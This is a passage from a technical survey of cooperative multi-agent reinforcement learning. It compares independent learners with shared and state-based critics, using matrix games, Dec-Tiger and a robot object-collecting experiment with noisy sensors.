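| Agent 2 plays u₂ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays u₃ | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent 1's average against random play | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

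The best outcome is for both agents to play u₁. But while agent 2 plays at random, u₁ gives agent 1 an average reward of −6.33, and only u₃ has a positive average. Agent 2's average rewards for u₁, u₂ and u₃ are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so it also prefers u₃. As each agent plays u₁ less often, u₁ becomes less attractive to the other. Agent 2 initially plays u₁ a third of the time, but if it divides its remaining choices equally between u₂ and u₃, it has to play u₁ about 65% of the time before u₁ becomes agent 1's best action.

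The poor outcome where independent learners settle is called a shadowed equilibrium. Lyu and colleagues ran independent actor-critic agents 50 times and found that both agents settled on action u₃, for a payoff of 5. From there, agent 2 could raise the payoff to 6 by switching to u₂, and agent 1 could then raise it to 7 by doing the same. After that, neither agent could gain by changing its action alone.

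In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021), Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues had agents play the game 25 times per episode. Independent PPO scored 175, or 7 per round, and so did MAPPO, which has a shared critic. Independent Q-learning averaged 195 over five runs, so at least one run must have found the payoff of 11, since no other payoff is above 7.

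### What noise adds

Noise weakens the relationship between what an agent observes and the return it gets. Suppose the return rises by one unit for each unit of a quantity x, and the agent's reading is y = x + e, where x and the error e are independent and Gaussian. The best line for predicting the return from the reading has the slope

Cov(x, y) / Var(y) = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

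The error adds only to the denominator. With a signal variance of 1, the slope is 0.8 when the noise standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.5 when it is 1.

The agent is right to learn a flatter slope from noisy readings, but a weaker relationship takes longer to detect. If most of the variation in the return comes from other sources, such as teammates, the agent needs about 1.25 times as many samples at the lower noise level as it would without noise, and twice as many at the higher. An agent with memory can recover some of the loss by averaging its readings. The average of four independent readings at the higher noise level gives a slope of 0.8 again.

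Noise also makes teammates harder to predict. In the signal game, two agents receive separate signals about a hidden state and score only if both name it. If each signal is correct with probability q, the signals agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². They agree about 75% of the time at q = 0.85 but only 52% at q = 0.6, where an agent can predict the choice of a teammate that follows its signal only slightly better than chance.

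In the Climb Game, such errors can make the best joint action not worth the risk. Suppose both agents have learned to play u₁, but a sensor fault makes agent 2 play u₂ one time in ten. The average payoff falls from 11 to 6.9, slightly less than the 7 they would get if both reliably played u₂.

### How the signal game can trap learners

At q = 0.6, agents in the signal game earn the most, 0.5, by ignoring their signals and always naming the same side. Independent learners can end up earning 0.36 instead.

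Let L be the probability that agent 2 names left when the state is left, and R the probability that it names right when the state is right. After a left signal, agent 1 earns qL on average by naming left and (1 − q)R by naming right. Agent 2 guesses at random at first, so L and R are both 0.5 and, with q = 0.6, the two values are 0.3 and 0.2. Agent 1 therefore learns to follow its signal. The same calculation applies to right signals and to agent 2. As both agents learn to follow their signals, L and R rise together from 0.5 to 0.6, and following a signal always earns 1.5 times as much as contradicting it. The agents end up following their signals every time and earn 0.36 on average, and neither can earn more by changing its behaviour alone.

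The trap catches only teams whose initial leans toward left or right are tiny or cancel out. When an agent's signal points right, naming left earns more reward on average only if L is more than 1.5 times R. A teammate that ignores its signal and names left more than 60% of the time meets that condition. A smaller lean can also grow during training, because each agent's lean to the left makes naming left more rewarding for the other. With plain gradient ascent on the probabilities at q = 0.6, agents that both start by naming left 51% of the time, whatever their signals, escape the trap and end up always naming left. With softmax policies, the usual choice for neural networks, a 51% lean dies out but a 53% lean grows until both agents always name left.

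Without sensors, any shared preference for one side would grow until both agents always named that side, earning 0.5. Sensors can therefore lower the learners' score at this noise level, even though the best possible plan with sensors is no worse than the best without them.

Distributed Q-learning works in the Climb Game but fails in the signal game. It assumes that bad results come from teammates' mistakes, so each agent keeps only the best return each action has produced. In the Climb Game, agent 1 then values its actions at 11, 7 and 6, and the team finds the best outcome. In the signal game, every answer is sometimes right, so every action ends up with a value of 1 and the agents learn nothing. Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that uses a lower learning rate for results that are worse than expected than for those that are better. If the lower rate is a tenth of the higher one, the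 values of 0.3 and 0.2 in the signal game become about 0.81 and 0.71, which are far too high but still in the right order.

### Own rewards and shared rewards

If the team's reward is the sum of n independent contributions with equal variance, an agent that receives the whole sum gets a reward with n times the variance of its own contribution, but its actions have the same effect on that reward. With six robots, each needs roughly six times as many samples to learn the effect of its own moves equally well. Dividing the sum by six doesn't help, because it shrinks the robot's own contribution by the same factor. Noisy sensors make this worse, since a teammate's misreadings change everyone's reward.

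Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, compared shared and individual rewards in a two-player version of the game Space Invaders. They expected the shared reward to be a noisy signal for independent learners, since an agent can receive a large reward after doing nothing. But independent Q-learning did about as well with either kind of reward. They suggest that identical rewards help the agents connect their actions with each other's. The small number of players may also explain the result, because the variance only doubles with two agents. The players also shared network weights and could pass through each other, so they had little need to coordinate.

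Individual rewards are less noisy than a shared team reward, but they can conflict with the team's goal. A robot rewarded only for the objects it delivers itself gets nothing for leaving a nearby object to a teammate or for backing out of an aisle that another robot needs.

In the signal game, rewarding agents individually can help or harm the team. If each agent earns 1 for being right itself, following its signal earns it q on average, and always naming left earns it 0.5. Both agents therefore follow their signals whenever q is above 0.5. At q = 0.85, this moves them away from always naming left, which is a worse plan, and earns the team 0.7225, the most that separate agents can earn. At q = 0.6, the team earns only 0.36 however well the agents learn, because following the signal maximizes each agent's own reward but is a bad plan for the team.

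### Results without noise

A 2020 result from StarCraft battles revived interest in independent learning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared independent PPO with published results for MAPPO. On the hard map "corridor", independent PPO won 80% of battles and MAPPO won none. On a map with six units against eight, independent PPO won 60% and MAPPO about 9%. Both won practically every battle on two easy maps. The comparison shows that the independent agents could do without a critic that sees the true state. It doesn't show that they could learn entirely alone, because they shared weights. The researchers suggest that StarCraft lacks traps like the one in the Climb Game because agents can make a difficult joint choice in a series of easier steps.

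Papoudakis and colleagues did not find the same advantage in 2021, when they tuned nine methods and tested them on 25 tasks, again with shared weights in the main comparison. On "corridor", independent PPO had a return of 17.97 and MAPPO 17.14, so MAPPO's earlier score of zero probably reflected how it had been set up. MAPPO was well ahead on two other StarCraft maps. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO scored 49.42 and independent PPO 31.82, but with two robots they scored 21.16 and 20.22. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the narrow passages, where four robots block one another unless they coordinate. Independent Q-learning scored below 1 in the warehouse, where rewards are rare.

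We can learn little about noisy sensors from these StarCraft results. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the benchmark's observations are deterministic, so a given state always produces the same readings. *SMACv2* (2022) shows that agents can do well on a range of the original maps when they know only their own identity and the time step, and it introduces a more random version of the benchmark. Even on that version, *AgentMixer* (2024) found that policies with partial views did about as well as one that received the full state.

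Newer comparisons do not consistently favour either independent learning or centralised training. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, independent PPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, but QMIX, a centralised value-based method, beat independent Q-learning in several. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), which uses a board game, MAPPO learned faster than the independent learners and kept a higher return.

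The 2026 study by Tessera and colleagues helps explain why such results transfer poorly to noisy settings. They trained independent PPO and MAPPO without shared weights on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks, with and without memory. Memory reliably helped in only 16 scenarios. In the other 21, agents could do about as well from their latest observation alone, so those scenarios hardly test whether a learner can combine several unreliable readings.

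## What does a shared critic change in theory?

The usual argument for a shared critic is that it makes training steadier and assigns credit better. A local critic learns the value of an action from the rewards that follow it, which also depend on what the teammates did. A critic that receives the teammates' actions can account for them, so its targets shift less. It can also estimate how much the team's reward would have changed if one agent had acted differently, and so credit each agent for its own contribution. Saleh Abadi and colleagues give both reasons when they describe standard practice.

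Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) note in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that earlier papers suggested shared critics speed up training, reduce variance and make agents more robust. They found no proof of these claims and no comparison with local critics, so they worked out how each kind of critic affects the agents' updates, assuming that its values are exactly right. Most of the claims fail under that assumption.

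Their simplest example is the Morning Game, in which agent 1 picks the food for breakfast, agent 2 picks the drink, and both receive the same payoff.

| | Agent 1 picks pickles | Agent 1 picks cereal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks vodka | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 picks milk | 0 | 3 |

### The average update is the same

Suppose both agents still choose at random. Agent 1's local critic assigns cereal a value of 1.5, because cereal earns 3 with milk and 0 with vodka. It assigns pickles a value of 0.5. A shared critic assigns a separate value to each of the four breakfasts. The local value of cereal is the average of the two shared values for breakfasts with cereal.

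The same relation holds in any Dec-POMDP. If h and a are the histories and actions of all the agents, then

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ],

where the average is over the teammates' histories and actions.

Each policy update multiplies one of these values by ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), the direction that makes the agent's action more likely. That direction depends only on the agent's own history and action, so it is the same in every case the average covers, and we can take it outside the average:

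E[ Q(h, a) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ] = E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ].

The left side is the average update with a history-based shared critic, and the right side is the average update with a local critic.

In the Morning Game, suppose agent 1 has one adjustable score per food. The update to the cereal score is the critic's value times ½ after cereal and times −½ after pickles. With the local critic, the average update is (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.25. With the shared critic, it is (1.5 + 0 − 0 − 0.5)/4, which is also 0.25.

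A shared critic of this kind doesn't help the agents coordinate, on average. It can learn that the best outcome in the Climb Game is worth 11, but the agents still drift to the same poor equilibrium because each one's update averages over what the other currently does. The agents face the same problem in the signal game at q = 0.6 with either critic. Lyu and colleagues also tested a task called Move Box, where two agents push a heavy box to a near target for a reward of 10 or a far one for 100. The agents settled for 10 with both kinds of critic.

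The shared critic receives all the histories, but the averaging prevents it from steering agents towards behaviour that would work only if they could pool their observations.

### The individual updates vary more

When agent 1 draws cereal, the local critic always supplies 1.5, while the shared critic supplies 3 or 0 depending on the drink. To compare the variances in general, take a single policy weight and write g for its component of ∇log πᵢ. The two average updates are equal, so the difference in variance is the difference between the mean squares:

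E[ Q²g² ] − E[ Qᵢ²g² ] = E[ Var(Q | hᵢ, aᵢ) g² ].

The shared critic's updates vary at least as much as the local critic's, because the mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance, which is never negative. In the Morning Game, the variance of the update is 0.25 with the local critic and 0.5625 with the shared one.

The extra variance has two sources, which we can separate exactly:

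Var(Q | hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Var(Q | h, aᵢ) ] + Var( E[Q | h, aᵢ] ),

where the outer average and the outer variance are over the teammates' histories, with agent i's history and action fixed. The first term is what remains when all the histories are known and only the teammates' choices are random. Lyu and colleagues call it multi-action variance. The second term, multi-observation variance, comes from differences in what the teammates have observed. The Morning Game has only the first, because there is nothing to observe.

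Their example of the second is the Guess Game. Two agents each observe a random bit and then choose a bit. The team scores 10 if each choice matches the other agent's observation, −10 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Neither agent knows anything about the other's bit, so it can do no better than guess. If both choose at random, a local critic values every action at 0, with a variance of 0. A shared critic receives both bits and both choices, so its value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0, but the variance is ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 100 = 50.

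Only half of that variance of 50 comes from observations. Each match adds 5 to the score and each miss subtracts 5. Whether agent 1 matches depends on the bit agent 2 observed, which contributes 25, and whether agent 2 matches depends on the bit agent 2 chose, which contributes the other 25. In the 2021 version of the game, each agent earns r for its own match and −r for a miss, and all of the variance, r², comes from the teammate's observation.

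The shared critic's values are more accurate in this game, but the extra accuracy reflects which guesses were lucky. An agent that learns from these values has to average out that luck over many episodes.

### When observation noise adds to the variance

The signal game, in which both agents must name a hidden state from separate signals of accuracy q, shows how the second term changes with noise. Suppose both agents almost always follow their signals, so that their choices add almost no variance of their own. When agent 1 names the state its signal favours, a local critic estimates the value as q². A shared critic receives both signals, so its estimate is 0 if they differ, because the agents then name different states, and q²/(q² + (1 − q)²) if they agree.

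| Signal accuracy q | Local value | Shared value, signals agree | Shared value, signals differ | Variance of shared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.086 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.179 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.120 |

The variance would be zero with perfect signals. It rises as noise increases and later falls, but only because the values shrink. Relative to the squared local value, the variance keeps rising, from 0.10 at q = 0.95 to 0.92 at q = 0.6.

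Noise has this effect when it makes a teammate's observations harder for an agent to predict from its own, and the teammate acts on those observations. If both agents always receive the same signal, right or wrong, agent 1's history already reveals agent 2's, and the observation variance is zero at any q. If both agents always name left regardless of their signals, the teammate's signal matters only for what it reveals about the state. The variance after a left signal is then 0.042 at q = 0.85 and 0.009 at q = 0.6, so more noise reduces it in this case.

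The closest experimental evidence comes from Capture Target, a task in which agents have to catch a moving target at the same moment. When Lyu and colleagues enlarged the grid from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 cells, the shared critic fell behind the local one. They attribute this to observation variance alone. But a larger grid also gives the shared critic many more combinations of histories to learn, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of noisy updates from that of a badly trained critic.

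### Dec-Tiger

The results so far concern critics that use histories. Many shared critics instead receive the true state, which is usually much more compact than a set of histories. Dec-Tiger is the standard example of what can go wrong. A tiger is behind the left or right door with equal probability. At each step, two agents each listen or open a door. If both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise. Opening a door ends the episode.

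| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Phan and colleagues work through a two-step episode in which the tiger is behind the right door. Both agents listen in the first step, and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left while agent 2 hears it on the right.

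| Joint action | State-based value | History-based value |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen again | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the left (safe) door | 20 | −15 |
| Both open the right (tiger's) door | −50 | −15 |

The contradictory signals cancel, so given the joint history, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the same door together is worth (20 − 50)/2 = −15 on average, and listening again is the best choice. A method that picks the action with the highest state-based value would have both agents open the left door for 20. The agents cannot reliably choose the safe door, because the tiger is behind the left door in half of the episodes with these signals.

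However, an actor-critic method averages values over episodes instead of choosing the highest value in each state. Opening the left door after these signals has a value of 20 half the time and −50 the other half, which averages to the correct −15. In this last step, a critic that receives the state adds a variance of 35² = 1,225, but no bias.

### How a state-based critic becomes biased

The bias appears when the critic must also predict what the agents will do later. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it can occur, and the 2024 paper gives a worked example. Both agents listen twice, and each then opens the door its own signals favour, or a random door if its signals are tied. The final step earns −12.175 on average, because the agents open different doors about a quarter of the time. Each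 round of listening earns −2, so the plan is worth −2 − 2 − 12.175 = −16.175 at the start.

Lyu and colleagues calculate that a state-based critic instead assigns listening a value of −18.175. The tiger never moves, so the critic's input is the same at all three steps of the episode. The agents listen in two of the three, so from the state alone they appear to listen with probability ⅔ at every step. Agents that really behaved this way would listen twice more on average after a first listen before opening a door. That makes three listens in all, which gives a value of −6 − 12.175 = −18.175.

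The error is small at the start and much larger later on. The same rules give these values for the first listen, when the agents have heard nothing, and for the second:

| What the agents have heard so far | Chance that the tiger is on the right | True value of listening | State-based value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −16.18 | −18.18 |
| One heard left, the other right | 50% | −52.67 | −18.18 |
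| Both heard right | 97% | −1.00 | −18.18 |

The histories in the first two rows imply the same chances for the tiger's position, so averaging state-based values over those chances must give both histories the same value. But their true values differ widely, because the agents lean towards different doors after contradictory signals. In general, a state-based value averages over all the histories that lead to a state, and later averaging cannot separate them again. A history-based value keeps them separate because it averages only over the states that are possible after one particular history.

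Lyu and colleagues prove that errors in a state-based critic's values don't always cancel out in the updates. They also prove that whenever such a critic is unbiased, its updates vary at least as much as those from a history-based shared critic, so it never improves on the history-based critic in both bias and variance.

### Why gathering information seems worthless

In the Dec-Tiger plan, a state-based critic always estimates the team's future reward at −16.175, an average over the listening and opening steps. Listening gives a reward of −2 and leaves the state unchanged, so the critic's estimate stays the same. Every listen therefore looks 2 worse than expected, however much the agents have just learned, and training makes listening less likely. When they finally open a door, the average reward of −12.175 is 4 better than the critic's estimate, so opening the door gets the credit for what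 they heard.

With a local critic, the estimate rises from −16.175 to −14.175 after the first listen, because one of the two 2-point deductions has already been made. This 2-point gain cancels the 2 points lost by listening, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. If a team had a better plan for using its signals, opening without listening would have a lower value than listening. The local critic's values would reflect that difference, but the state-based critic's estimate would still be the same before and after each listen.

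This bias comes from the critic's estimate of future rewards. If training instead uses the actual return for the rest of the episode and subtracts the state-based value only as a baseline, the update is correct on average. Given an agent's history, the state doesn't affect which action it draws, so the subtraction cannot favour one action over another. Practical methods often combine the two approaches, using actual rewards for several steps and an estimate after that.

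Lyu and colleagues show that a state-based critic is unbiased if every agent reacts only to its latest observation and the state fully determines that observation. The state then determines how the agents behave, so averaging over histories loses nothing. Random sensor error violates the second condition. It also tends to violate the first, because agents with unreliable sensors do better if they remember earlier readings.

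Many benchmarks come close to meeting both conditions, which helps explain why state-based critics became standard. Lyu and colleagues found that state-based critics performed best in most of the original StarCraft scenarios they tested, where observations contain no random error.

### Giving the critic both history and state

The remedy is a critic Q(h, s, a) that receives the joint history as well as the state. For any given history, the average of its values over the possible states is exactly the history-based value:

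E[ Q(h, s, a) | h ] = Q(h, a).

Such a critic no longer gives a single value to episodes in which the agents have heard different things, so the average update is correct again. In the table above, it could have a separate value for each row and each position of the tiger.

Adding the state increases the variance for the same reason as adding the teammates' histories did. With exact values, the order is

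Var(history and state) ≥ Var(joint history) ≥ Var(local history).

Despite this, Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories by default when the nature of a task is unclear. In Predator and Prey, a pursuit task, this critic did clearly better late in training than critics given only one of the two. They attribute this to the state making the values easier to learn and the history keeping them unbiased.

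The kind of critic a method has isn't always obvious. In Saleh Abadi and colleagues' version of MAPPO, the critic receives only the state, while in Phan and colleagues' version it also receives the agent's current observation but not its earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues describe MAPPO's critic as using both history and state. Phan and colleagues count QMIX among the methods that rely on state-based values, whereas Lyu and colleagues place it with those that use histories and states, because only its mixing network uses the true state.

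### Critics have to be learned

All these theorems assume that the critics have converged to the exact values of the current policies. Lyu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and it removes the main practical reason for having a shared critic.

In the Morning Game, cereal with milk earns 3 every time, so a shared critic needs only a few samples to learn its value. A local critic doesn't receive agent 2's choice, so its samples for cereal are sometimes 3 and sometimes 0, and it has to average them. The correct average also changes when agent 2 does. If agent 2 goes from choosing milk half the time to 90% of the time, the local value of cereal rises from 1.5 to 2.7, and the local critic lags behind. The shared critic's values for the four breakfasts remain correct. In longer tasks, its values change too, because they depend on what all the agents will do later, but it still avoids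 the randomness in the teammates' present actions.

Learning with either kind of critic therefore requires averaging over teammates. A local critic does this as it learns, and an incomplete or outdated average biases the agent's updates. With a shared critic, the averaging happens in the policy updates, which vary more as a result. In a one-step game, the same variance, Var(Q | hᵢ, aᵢ), appears in either the local critic's targets or the shared critic's values. Independent sensor errors that make teammates harder to predict increase this variance in both cases. Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of critic should always be better, and the two performed about equally well in most of their tests.

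Joint information can make a large difference to learning in practice. *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains drones to carry a load on cables, and in one test replaces a critic that receives the global state with one that receives only what the drones themselves observe. The policy trained with the local critic failed to learn to control the load's position and orientation properly, and its performance collapsed near the end of training. The researchers suggest that global information made the values more accurate, though they did not measure the accuracy. This is only one task, but in it the difficulty of learning the values could easily outweigh the extra variance.

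### What a baseline does to the variance

The variance theorem also compares critics whose values multiply the updates directly. Most methods first subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the agent would have done on average. A baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the average update unchanged, but can change its variance a great deal. In the Morning Game, with both agents still choosing at random, the possibilities for agent 1 are:

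| What multiplies the update | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Local critic's value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared critic's value | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Actual payoff minus the overall average | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Actual payoff minus the average for the teammate's drink | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Local critic's value minus the overall average | 0.25 | 0 |

The payoff averages 1 overall, 1.5 when the teammate's drink is milk and 0.5 when it is vodka. Computing the average for each drink requires joint information. COMA, one of the first deep methods with a shared critic, uses a similar baseline that depends on what the teammate does. Such a baseline removes the part of the payoff that agent 1 did not influence, which here lowers the variance from 0.3125 to 0.25. In this sense, the claim that a shared critic improves credit assignment is correct.

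The last row still has the lowest variance, but it requires an exact local critic whose value replaces the payoff. A method that relies mostly on actual returns, as PPO often does, cannot get variance that low, and a better-informed baseline can help it. The theorem and the common belief that shared critics reduce variance are therefore often about different uses of the critic.

*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) analyses this effect for teams in which training controls only some of the agents. It compares a critic that receives only the controlled agents' histories with one that also receives the other agents' histories. Both give the correct advantage on average, but the extra histories can lower its variance because the baseline then follows the action values more closely. The paper recommends including them. However, it doesn't prove that they reduce variance in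 general over the situations that agents actually visit, or show that lower variance in the advantage speeds up learning.

A critic can also receive more than one agent's information but less than everyone's. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a critic that receives the full state and all actions with critics that receive only the parts relevant to each agent. When both kinds are unbiased, the selective critics give lower total variance. When they are biased, the comparison depends on how accurate each critic is. For six warehouse robots, this suggests leaving a robot at the far end of the floor out of another robot's critic if its movements don't affect that other robot's reward.

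### Two meanings of lower variance

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) seems to contradict the theorem directly. Fan and Farina study competitive games such as poker, where agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. They write that a shared critic reduces variance by averaging over actions that an agent doesn't control.

Their target is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses to look several steps ahead. GAE adds up the differences between what the critic predicted and what then happened in the episode played. If later actions are random, these differences are random too, even when the critic is exact. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins 1 if the two players choose the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2 chooses second, without seeing the first choice, and picks each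 side half the time. Either choice player 1 makes is worth 0 on average, but GAE, when it uses the full episode, scores it as 1 or −1, so the mean squared error is 1.

Fan and Farina use a shared critic with a value for each action to replace the sampled later actions with an average over all possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. In matching pennies, the estimate is then 0 every time if the critic is exact. They prove that a sufficiently accurate critic of this kind has a lower mean squared error than GAE with an exact state-value critic, provided some later choice is random and affects the outcome.

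The theorem measures this error with the true state and the current action held fixed. Lyu and colleagues hold only the agent's own history and action fixed. For any estimate X used in an update, the two are related by

Var(X | hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Var(X | h, s, a) ] + Var( E[X | h, s, a] ),

where the outer average and variance on the right are over what agent i doesn't know: the state, and the teammates' histories and actions. Fan and Farina reduce the first term, the randomness that remains after everything about the present is fixed. The theorem by Lyu and colleagues concerns the second term, the differences between situations that look identical to the agent. A shared critic that separates those situations leaves the second term in the updates, even if it removes the first completely. In poker, a player with the same hand would still receive different values depending on the opponent's hidden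 cards.

An exact local critic removes both terms, since it gives one value for each history and action. Fan and Farina compare their method with GAE, not with an exact local critic, so both theorems can be true. Their comparison is arguably closer to practice, because nobody has such a critic. In three medium-sized games, their method produced policies that were at least 15% less exploitable by a perfect opponent than those from independent PPO, MAPPO and two other methods.

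The benefit may be smaller in a cooperative team. Good poker play has to stay random because opponents would otherwise learn to predict it, so the variance from later actions never goes away. A cooperative team doesn't need randomness, so its later actions become more predictable as it learns, leaving less of this variance for any critic to remove. The variance from independent sensor errors remains, because learning doesn't make the sensors less noisy.

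## How does performance fall as observation noise grows?

Independent sensor errors make learning harder with either kind of critic, but the theory doesn't quantify the loss in team return. The most direct measurement for separately trained agents comes from Motokawa and Sugawara's object-collecting game, where each of six robots has its own network and learns only from its own rewards.

### Six robots with faulty sensors

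The floor is a 25 × 25 grid of cells divided into three rooms. It always holds 25 objects, because a new one appears whenever a robot collects one. A robot earns 1 for each object and loses 1 for each collision. Each episode lasts 200 steps. The sensors are faulty during training too, so the robots can learn which readings to trust.

The experiment compares clean sensors with three patterns of noise:

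- Clean: the robot sees a patch 7 cells wide, without errors.
- Random extra ring: the patch is 9 cells wide, and each reading in the outermost ring flips with probability 0.5.
- Errors at the edge: the patch is 7 cells wide, and readings in its outermost ring flip with probability 0.2.
- Errors everywhere: the patch is 7 cells wide, and the probability of a flip is 0.2 in the outermost ring, 0.1 in the next ring and 0.05 in the eight cells around the robot.

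The robots used one of two learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the value of each move. An implicit quantile network (IQN) estimates the whole range of returns that might follow a move. Each method ran once with an ordinary network and once with an attention network called DA3-X, which gives four learners in all. These are the objects they collected per episode at the end of training, averaged over ten trials:

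| Noise | DQN | DA3-DQN | IQN | DA3-IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 209.77 | 232.12 | 235.09 | 239.86 |
| Random extra ring | 208.02 | 230.37 | 234.84 | 240.23 |
| Errors at the edge | 156.85 | 185.19 | 176.48 | 178.90 |
| Errors everywhere | 41.88 | 81.01 | 47.71 | 75.55 |

And these are their collisions per episode, first with other robots and then with walls:

| Noise | DQN | DA3-DQN | IQN | DA3-IQN |
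|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.62 / 4.63 | 1.22 / 4.11 | 0.91 / 3.43 | 1.13 / 3.30 |
| Random extra ring | 1.89 / 5.01 | 1.28 / 2.77 | 1.16 / 3.57 | 1.20 / 3.10 |
| Errors at the edge | 1.69 / 3.75 | 0.96 / 2.57 | 1.18 / 2.99 | 1.05 / 2.71 |
| Errors everywhere | 18.16 / 13.28 | 7.16 / 4.76 | 11.81 / 9.62 | 7.33 / 5.34 |

Every learner loses less than 1% of its objects when the random extra ring is added, although nearly 40% of the cells in view then carry no information. With errors at the edge, learners lose between 20% and 25% of their objects. With errors everywhere, plain DQN loses 80% and DA3-DQN loses 65%.

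### Why errors nearby cost so much

The last two conditions differ by only a few errors. A robot receives three grids, one each for robots, objects and cells hidden behind walls. The outermost ring of each grid has 24 cells, and on average 4.8 of them are wrong. When errors occur everywhere, there are on average 1.6 more in the next ring and 0.4 more in the cells around the robot. With these two extra errors per grid, plain DQN's result falls from 157 objects to 42.

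One likely reason is that a robot can check a distant reading by moving closer. When only the edge of the view is noisy, a robot that heads for a false object wastes a step or two before the object's cell enters the reliable part of its view and the object disappears. When there are errors everywhere, no part of the view is reliable. If the objects were spread evenly across the floor, one cell in 25 would hold one, and a reported object would be real 14% of the time in the outermost ring, 27% in the next ring and 44% in the cells next to the robot.

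Collisions depend even more on the nearest cells. Errors at the edge hardly change them, but with errors everywhere, plain DQN's collisions with other robots rise from 1.62 to 18.16. Other robots are so rare that most reports of one in a neighbouring cell are false. With five other robots spread evenly over 625 cells, such a report would be right about 13% of the time. A robot that reacted to every report would constantly make detours, so it may do better to accept some collisions.

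The number of objects therefore understates how much performance falls. If the team loses one point for each collision in the table, plain DQN's net score falls by 95%, from about 204 to 10, and DA3-DQN's falls by 70%, from 227 to 69. If two robots that collide each lose a point, the drops are larger.

The effect of errors at the edge is harder to interpret. A robot that ignored its outermost ring would have a clean view 5 cells wide, but Motokawa and Sugawara did not test robots with that view. If such robots also collected about 157 objects, the noisy ring would be of no use to plain DQN, and the 25% loss would be the effect of a narrower view.

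All four networks also choose each move from the current readings alone. A robot with memory could compare successive readings of the same cell, so these losses are probably larger than necessary.

### What the attention network does

DA3-X processes a robot's view in four steps:

1. It turns each cell into a list of 64 numbers that represents what the three grids show there, and adds a code for the cell's position.
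2. It adds one more list of 64 numbers, the saliency vector, which belongs to no cell.
3. It compares the saliency vector with every cell and gives cell j the weight wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d). Here q is a learned summary of the saliency vector, kⱼ is a learned summary of the cell, and d is the length of these summaries. The sum runs over all the cells and the saliency vector itself, so the weights add up to 1. Four such comparisons run side by side.
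4. It combines the information from the cells in proportion to their weights, and uses only the updated saliency vector to value the moves.

A cell with a weight near zero therefore barely affects the robot's move. Motokawa and Sugawara mapped the average weights for trained DA3-DQN robots. With clean sensors, a robot gave the most weight to the four cells it could enter next and to the cells with objects. When the random extra ring was added, almost all of its weights were 0.000. With errors at the edge, the robot still favoured its neighbouring cells and the objects, but the remaining weight was spread slightly more widely.

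The pattern changed when there were errors everywhere. The average weight per cell was 0.066 in the eight cells around the robot, 0.018 in the next ring and 0.006 in the outermost ring. Multiplied by the number of cells in each ring, these averages give about 53%, 29% and 14% of the total weight. Cells that appeared to hold objects or robots received no extra weight. The robot seems to have weighted readings by how reliable their position was, regardless of what they showed. But each map covers one robot in one situation, so we can't tell how typical it is.

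Plain DQN and IQN lost as little performance to a useless ring as the versions with attention did, so attention isn't needed to ignore one. Attention clearly helped IQN only under the heaviest noise, where it added 28 objects (58%). In the other three conditions it added 2 to 5 objects, while the standard deviations were about 15 to 21.

Adding attention to DQN raised the total by at least 22 objects in every condition, and by 39 with errors everywhere. Part of this gain may come from removing pooling layers rather than from attention. Plain DQN has these layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block and so blur its location, but DA3-DQN does not.

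Motokawa and Sugawara didn't test a method with a shared critic, so their results don't show that the robots lost more because they trained separately. The four conditions also don't form a single scale of noise, because they differ in both the number and location of errors.

### When the return hides the damage

*OmniPiano* tested piano playing with independent PPO, but here the agents shared a reward. Two agents played "Winter Wind", which has the most notes per second of the 16 pieces in the benchmark's difficulty comparison. Each agent controlled two robot hands and half of the keyboard, and saw 49 of the 88 keys.

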